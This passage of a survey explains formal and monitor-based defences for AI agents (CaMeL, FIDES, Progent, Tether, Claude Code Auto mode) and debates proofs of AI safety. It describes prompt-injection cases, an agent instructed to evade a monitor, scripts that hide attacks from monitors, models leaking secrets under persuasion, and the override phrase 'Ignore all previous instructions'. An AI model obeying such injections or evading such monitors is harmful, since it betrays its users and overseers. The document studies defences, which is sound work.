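*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that updates based on malicious text may relax those policies. The solver largely addresses the concern about updates, as long as someone reviews the added permissions, but it can't check whether the initial policy was correct.

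### When the agent itself may be hostile

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent treat the user's request as trusted and protect the agent from what it reads afterwards. Two other designs also protect users from an agent that works against them, whatever the reason.

Odersky and colleagues use a compiler to reject code that could leak secret data. The agent writes its actions as a Scala program and receives secret files in a wrapper called Classified. A function that counts the words in a contract compiles, but one that copies the contract into an email does not. The word count also stays in the wrapper, so the agent sees only asterisks, while the user sees the number on screen.

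They tested the wrapper with two models on 131 trials each, including 11 in which users tried to talk the agent into revealing secrets. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of those 11 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. The protection therefore didn't depend on how well a company had trained its model.

Odersky and colleagues describe their Scala system's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's, but the results vary widely. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81 percent of the office tasks, while the Scala system completed 53 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1 percent of the travel tasks, while the Scala system completed 64 percent.

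The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover the external programs that coding agents constantly launch. A one-line command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers, and this may not be apparent from the command's text. Tether, a system that Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) presented in November, therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It infers which files the command read, copied or sent from the command's calls to the operating system. If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

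Suppose an agent has access to a public status report and a confidential inventory.

1. The agent uploads the report to an outside website. Tether allows this because the report is labelled Public.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to Sensitive.
3. The agent runs the same upload command again, and Tether blocks it.

The two-state automaton for secret files would have banned every upload after the agent accessed the inventory. Tether attaches the label to the file, so the agent can still upload public files.

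The policy has 24 rules. Machine-checked proofs in Lean establish seven invariants for allowed action sequences of any length. One invariant is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network.

These proofs assume that Tether infers the actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference with randomly generated file operations and with an agent told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts against the first version and in none against the third. As in earlier studies of verified systems, the bugs were in the unproved layer that connects the proved component to the real machine.

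On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). Fifty of those 74 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which a user might well want to know about. Another 17 were stopped for commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. The researchers refined the shared rules on recorded runs from the same benchmarks, so a policy written without seeing those runs might miss some attacks.

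| Design | What it guarantees | Who writes the rules | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and each call satisfies its tool's policy | Developers, with a policy for each tool | 87% of tasks completed without it, 65% with it |
| FIDES | No direct flow of data that the policy forbids | Developers, who also label the data | 84% without it, 50% with it |
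| Progent | No added permission without approval | A language model, plus any fixed rules people add | 88% with or without it |
| Typed capabilities in Scala | The agent's own code can't leak data marked as secret | Programmers, in about 1,000 reusable lines and a few hundred for each new field | 43% of software repairs without it, 42% with it |
| Tether | The inferred actions preserve the proved invariants | Researchers and a language model, in repeated rounds | 4.7% of harmless runs stopped |

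The last column can't be used to rank the designs, because the models and tasks differ. All five designs assume that the agent can act only through the gate. For example, Sistla and colleagues exclude sandbox escapes and attacks on the operating system's kernel from Tether's scope.

### Permissions that nobody used

An attack can fail because the gate blocked it or because the agent ignored the injection. Attack success rates don't distinguish these causes, so a weak gate may look effective when the model rarely follows injections. Sharma and colleagues separated the two causes by testing each defence on calls that the agent never made.

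They compared several defences with two simple lists. The first, which names the tools each task needs but does not limit their arguments, would have allowed 99 of 609 attacks. The second, which also fixes the arguments by copying them from the benchmark's own solutions, would have allowed one. CaMeL would have allowed 16 and Progent 34. Restricting the tools therefore provides most of the protection, blocking 510 attacks. Fixing the arguments blocks another 98 but is harder, because a real user has no solutions to copy them from.

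Sharma and colleagues also counted unneeded calls that no attack in the benchmark uses, because a future one might. They gave each call c a weight w(c), from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A defence's leakage is

(total weight of the unneeded calls it allows) / (total weight of all unneeded calls).

Suppose two harmless reads and one bank transfer are all unnecessary for a task. A gate scores 2/29, or 7 percent, if it allows only the reads, and 27/29, or 93 percent, if it allows only the transfer. With Sonnet 5 writing the plans and policies, CaMeL leaked 9 percent and Progent 10 percent, but these figures are too uncertain to show which is tighter.

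### Monitors that estimate

Trained classifiers learn from examples to estimate whether a text contains an injection or whether an action looks harmful, so they don't need a written policy. Shi and colleagues ran three injection detectors on AgentDojo, all of which missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The detectors didn't generalize to this benchmark, though they may do well on data that resembles their training examples.

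Monitors based on large language models do better. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto mode in which a model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Sistla and colleagues tested Auto mode on the runs they had used for Tether, with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs stopped |
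|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it could check only the command, not what the script would do. The comparison favours Tether, since it includes only attacks that Tether's model of the computer covers. Tether's false alarms would still be a burden in practice because few runs are attacks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for every real alarm.

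Auto mode also leaves more permissions open. In Sharma and colleagues' test, it would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks, and it leaked 30 percent of the weighted total. But it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed only from 92.4 to 89.0 percent, and nobody had to write a policy for it. It is a reasonable choice for a user who would otherwise approve everything without looking.

### Five hundred attempts

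A monitor that blocks 99 percent of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can send more than one email. If the monitor blocks each attempt with probability b, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n gets through is

1 − bⁿ.

For b = 0.99 and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
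| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk below 1 percent over 500 attempts, the monitor could miss only about one attempt in 50,000. None of the benchmarks described here is large enough to measure a rate that low.

Real attempts are not independent. An exact copy of a blocked message will usually fail again, so the table overstates the chance of success for an attacker who resends it and understates it for one who learns from each failure. Research cited by Odersky and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to existing defences can get past them.

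Repeating an attempt does not make it more likely to get past a fixed rule. If an agent tries the forbidden upload 500 times under Tether, it fails every time unless it finds a bug or a gap in the rules. Results again depend on chance when a language model writes the plan or policy for each task. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical inputs, Progent gave the same answer on 92 to 95 percent of the calls and CaMeL on 97 to 98 percent. A call that one policy blocks may therefore get through under the next policy the model writes.

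### Harm within granted rights

No gate on tools, recipients and data flows can ensure that the content of a message is right. Suppose Ann asks an agent to send her manager a summary of her emails, and one email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES would send the empty summary, since Ann chose the tool and the recipient. A policy could require the text to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise ordinary email.

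Shi and colleagues exclude a similar attack from Progent's scope. If Ann asks an agent to buy a suitable printer, a seller can plant text that makes the agent prefer his printer. The rules permit buying any suitable printer, so they can't detect that the choice was corrupted.

A coding agent can also put a malicious change into a file it has permission to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28 percent of runs in one of their benchmarks and 22 percent in the other require examining the content, which no formal monitor can do. They suggest adding a trusted classifier, but the guarantee would then hold only if the classifier was right.

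Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. In *Agent libOS*, a design for controlling long-running agents, Zhang (2026) considers an attacker who combines actions that look plausible individually. Tether catches one such combination, copying a secret and then uploading the copy, because its labels follow the data. Other combinations need other rules. For example, a purchasing agent allowed to spend up to $1,000 per order can place fifty orders of $900. A running total would stop it, as it stops the pain pump, but someone has to think of adding one and decide which accounts and period it should cover.

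Some combinations of actions involve no quantity that a gate could add up. An agent might delete a slow test and, days later, change the code that the test checked. Programmers do both for good reasons. To block only the harmful pairs, a gate would need a specification of what the code is supposed to do, and most software has none.

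## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

A gate on an agent's tool calls can check that each call is authorized, but not what happens afterwards. If an AI system schedules a country's power stations, many authorized commands and a change in the weather could still lead to a blackout hours later. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to prove limits on such outcomes in advance. They intend the method for AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people.

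### Three components

The guarantee needs three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in that model.

For the power stations, the world model would describe the generators, the power lines and the range of possible demand and weather. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the verifier would have to show that the schedules keep the risk within that limit. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the schedules themselves, for example that no generator is scheduled above its rated power.

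Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows part of their scale.

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
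| Safety specification | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written formulas for a few properties | A formula for everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers can mix levels of rigour, for instance by modelling a sensor rigorously and its users only roughly. But if the simulator is inaccurate, even a flawless proof shows only what would happen in the simulator.

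### Bounding a probability

Many of these guarantees would be probabilistic. One way to prove them is with a *supermartingale certificate*, which extends invariants to events that involve chance.

Suppose a learned controller keeps a drone away from a wall in gusty wind. Each second the drone ends up one metre further from the wall or one metre closer, and a solver has shown that the probability of moving away is at least 2/3 at every distance. We give each distance n the score (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 at the wall. If the probability is exactly 2/3, the expected score after the next step is

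(2/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ,

the same as the current score. A higher probability of moving away makes it lower. When a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. A drone that starts 10 metres away therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever hitting the wall, however long it flies.

That bound holds in the world model, which may be wrong about the wind. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

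(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per second and ε at 1 in 10,000, this guarantee drops to 0.02 percent after a day. To keep it above 99 percent for a year, ε has to be below about 3 in 10 billion. Confirming that rate by observation, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 years without an error from one system, or one year without an error from 300 identical systems. The formula is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm, but it shows how accurate a model has to be to support a long-term guarantee.

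### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Their plan extends *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, and would work roughly as follows.

1. People write a specification, with help from AI.
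2. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checker verifies the proof. The checker for one proof language, Metamath, has only 300 lines of Python.
4. The hardware runs the program only if the check succeeds.

Powerful chips, drones and DNA-synthesis machines would all enforce such rules. A terrorist who wanted to make a virus and spread it by drone would then need a valid safety proof at every stage, from designing it to flying the drones.

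Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs deployed this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would then rewrite them as ordinary code. Models have become much better at writing formally verified programs since 2023, but rewriting everything a language model has learned is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a system may need to be at least an AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

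Their argument that there is no other path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a hostile AGI may find out how.

This is correct for a fully specified finite machine, because if no run breaks the rule, a complete list of the machine's states and steps proves that none does. But that proof might be too long to write down, so people can fail to prove that a flawless system is safe. The argument is a good reason not to trust unproved systems against very capable attackers, but it doesn't show that proof is the only way to make a system safe.

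A proof that a system meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification is right. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who talks a help desk into giving him a password has valid credentials, so a system that meets this specification can still let him in.

### What the proof is about

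A claim that an AI system is "provably safe" can mean very different things, depending on what someone has proved.

| Subject of the proof | Example | What the proof requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead | A formula for the inputs and outputs, and a network simple enough for a solver | The formula may have little to do with preventing harm |
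| Its output | An AI delivers a program with a proof that it works | A specification for each task | The specification may be wrong |
| Its container | A sandbox stops the AI from copying itself to another computer | A complete list of the ways out | The AI can do harm through permitted channels, for example by giving bad advice |
| Its effects on the world | The chance of a blackout stays below a limit | An accurate world model | Something happens that the model leaves out |

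Dalrymple and colleagues focus mainly on effects on the world. Their scheme allows any kind of AI system, even one nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show its outputs are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro combine proofs about programs with hardware that acts as a container.

Proofs about containers have support among security specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, with the stated purpose of preventing specific actions, such as an AI's unauthorized exfiltration. The report discloses that a co-founder of a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents helped write it.

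### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The original thesis, from early 2024, centred on a *gatekeeper*, a system that would let powerful AI act only within verified limits. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the planned applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

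In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, which would have given £18 million to a non-profit organisation. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the money to tools that help AI agents write, store and check proofs.

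ARIA then dropped the second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's research on languages for world models, specifications and proofs, which should lead to a dissertation-length definition. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. In early December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. A red team will attack the software in eight-week cycles. ARIA had not yet announced the teams from its first cybersecurity call. The programme ends in 2027.

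ARIA has therefore moved from proving things about AI's effects on the world towards using AI to prove things about software. Its stated reasons were the pace of AI progress and the weak prospects for international agreement, so the change is not evidence that a gatekeeper can't work, but it does mean the programme is no longer set up to test one.

### Too many states to list

One objection to all such plans is that nobody can check every state of a learned policy. A language model that reads text as *tokens*, or word fragments, from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

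The number is right, but the objection would also rule out proofs that already exist. Each of Claude's no-crash proofs covers far more inputs than that. Like the proof for the pump's counter, they use invariants that follow the program's structure, such as its loops and data structures, instead of listing the cases.

Proving a learned system safe may depend on whether its trained weights have a structure that a proof can follow. Programmers divide a program into functions and usually have an informal argument for why each one works, which a proof can make precise. Training adjusts the weights until the network scores well, but doesn't produce such an argument. Solvers for small networks do use the network's division into layers to compute bounds on its values one layer at a time, but these bounds don't identify which values represent a pedestrian or a lie.

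*Interpretability* research tries to find out what the numbers in a neural network represent, and Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on it to turn networks into code. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this has proven difficult and that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

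Lindsey gives other reasons for the change, including the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems. The two decisions are good evidence that a complete account is not close, but they are not good evidence that weights have no usable structure.

Some proofs can avoid the problem by using an invariant of the system's surroundings rather than of its weights. The drone's score is an example, since it depends only on the distance to the wall. For harder problems, Ammann suggests *neural certificates*, where AI learns such a function and a small checker confirms that it has the required properties. This is promising when a few measurements describe the danger, but nobody knows what measurement of a conversation would correspond to the drone's distance from the wall.

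### What Rice's theorem forbids

Critics also cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, as proof that verifying AI is impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever sends a message. For any program Q that sends no messages, we can write a new program that runs Q and then sends a message. The new program sends a message exactly when Q finishes, so the algorithm could determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the message-detecting algorithm can't exist.

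The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, and it allows a checker that, like Rust's compiler, rejects every program it can't prove safe. Proof-carrying code takes advantage of this by requiring the supplier to find the proof.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Questions about its output are decidable in principle, but the time needed to answer them is an obstacle. An agent that works in a loop with external storage is more like a general program, but a gate can still block any action that comes without a proof.

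### Physics, people and harm

The more serious objections concern the world model and the specification. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and points out that the next revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

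This is a convincing answer about undiscovered laws, but a model can also leave out known physics. The verified seL4 kernel could crash because its hardware model treated certain cache operations as harmless, even though a processor is much simpler than a city. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

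People are harder to model than processors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should include a set of possible human behaviours, rather than predict what a person will do, and that the system should have to be safe for all of them. This requirement can severely limit what the system is allowed to do, for example when driving on a road.

Suppose the model allows any pedestrian to run into the road at 3 m/s. Someone 2 metres from a car's path could be in it after t = 0.67 seconds. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, and travels vt metres before the pedestrian arrives. It can always either stop in time or get past first only if v²/(2a) ≤ vt, which means

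v ≤ 2at.

With braking at 5 m/s², the limit is 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), even ignoring the car's length and reaction time. Human drivers pass pedestrians at 50 km/h because they assume that people on the pavement will stay there. That speed can be approved only if the world model includes the same assumption, and the guarantee then doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

It may be impossible to define harm with a formula, as with the filter for harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that forbids only advice a chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimizes for it.

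Their main reply is to choose bounded tasks and define safety for the whole system. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a person without defining what a person looks like to a camera. Tegmark and Omohundro propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. These are useful goals, but the car's proof still depends on an assumption about how often the camera misses people, and the synthesizer's guarantee covers only the listed pathogens.

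Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but tests on a real machine have one advantage over a proof, because the machine is subject to all of physics, including whatever the engineers forgot to model.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's model may also consist of weights that nobody can interpret.

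### Patches, guards and whole systems

Supporters of proof can reasonably point to weaknesses in the alternative. Developers rely heavily on safety training, in which a model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this to patching software, because developers block each way around the training after someone finds it, but similar ways remain open. The paper reports that for 22 months, users could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by writing "Ignore all previous instructions".

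Williams-King and colleagues argue that C programs and language models share a weakness, since both fail to keep an attacker's data separate from instructions. They recommend designs that are secure from the start, as memory-safe languages are. The comparison describes the contest between attackers and defenders well, but the remedy only partly carries over to language models. CaMeL separates instructions from data in an agent, much as a memory-safe language separates a program's data from its control. But nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer, whereas memory safety has one that applies to every program.

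Bloomfield and Rushby agree that training can't provide enough assurance, and consider "aligning" opaque models intractable. But in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) they also call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They divide the way engineers develop critical systems, such as autopilots, into eight steps and find that the proposal covers only three: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them.

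The other five include hazard analysis, which searches for circumstances that could lead to harm, and requirements validation, which must show that the requirements address every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these two, together with the overall safety argument, the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the process. The aircraft accidents that began with faulty requirements support this view.

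Their alternative is to surround the AI with layers of external guards. In a car, the first guard might use machine learning to recognise pedestrians. A simpler guard could check it by braking for any large object on the radar. The last guard would be conventional software that engineers can fully analyse. The safety argument for the whole system then needs only weak assumptions about the AI.

How well combined guards work depends on whether they fail independently. If each of two guards misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. If the second guard also misses a tenth of the situations that the first misses, together they miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

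Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best for a system with a specific purpose, whose hazards engineers can list. They acknowledge that a general-purpose assistant's correct answers are hard to specify or check for. A guard for such an assistant needs a definition of harm just as much as a proof does. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on recovery after failures, which, as they note, doesn't help when the harm is irreversible.

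The two sides propose more similar designs than their criticisms of each other suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup that maintains a smaller set of safety rules if they don't. Ammann describes a learned controller with a monitor and a backup, and a proof about the combination. Both designs are versions of the Simplex architecture, and someone still has to decide which hazards the backup must handle.
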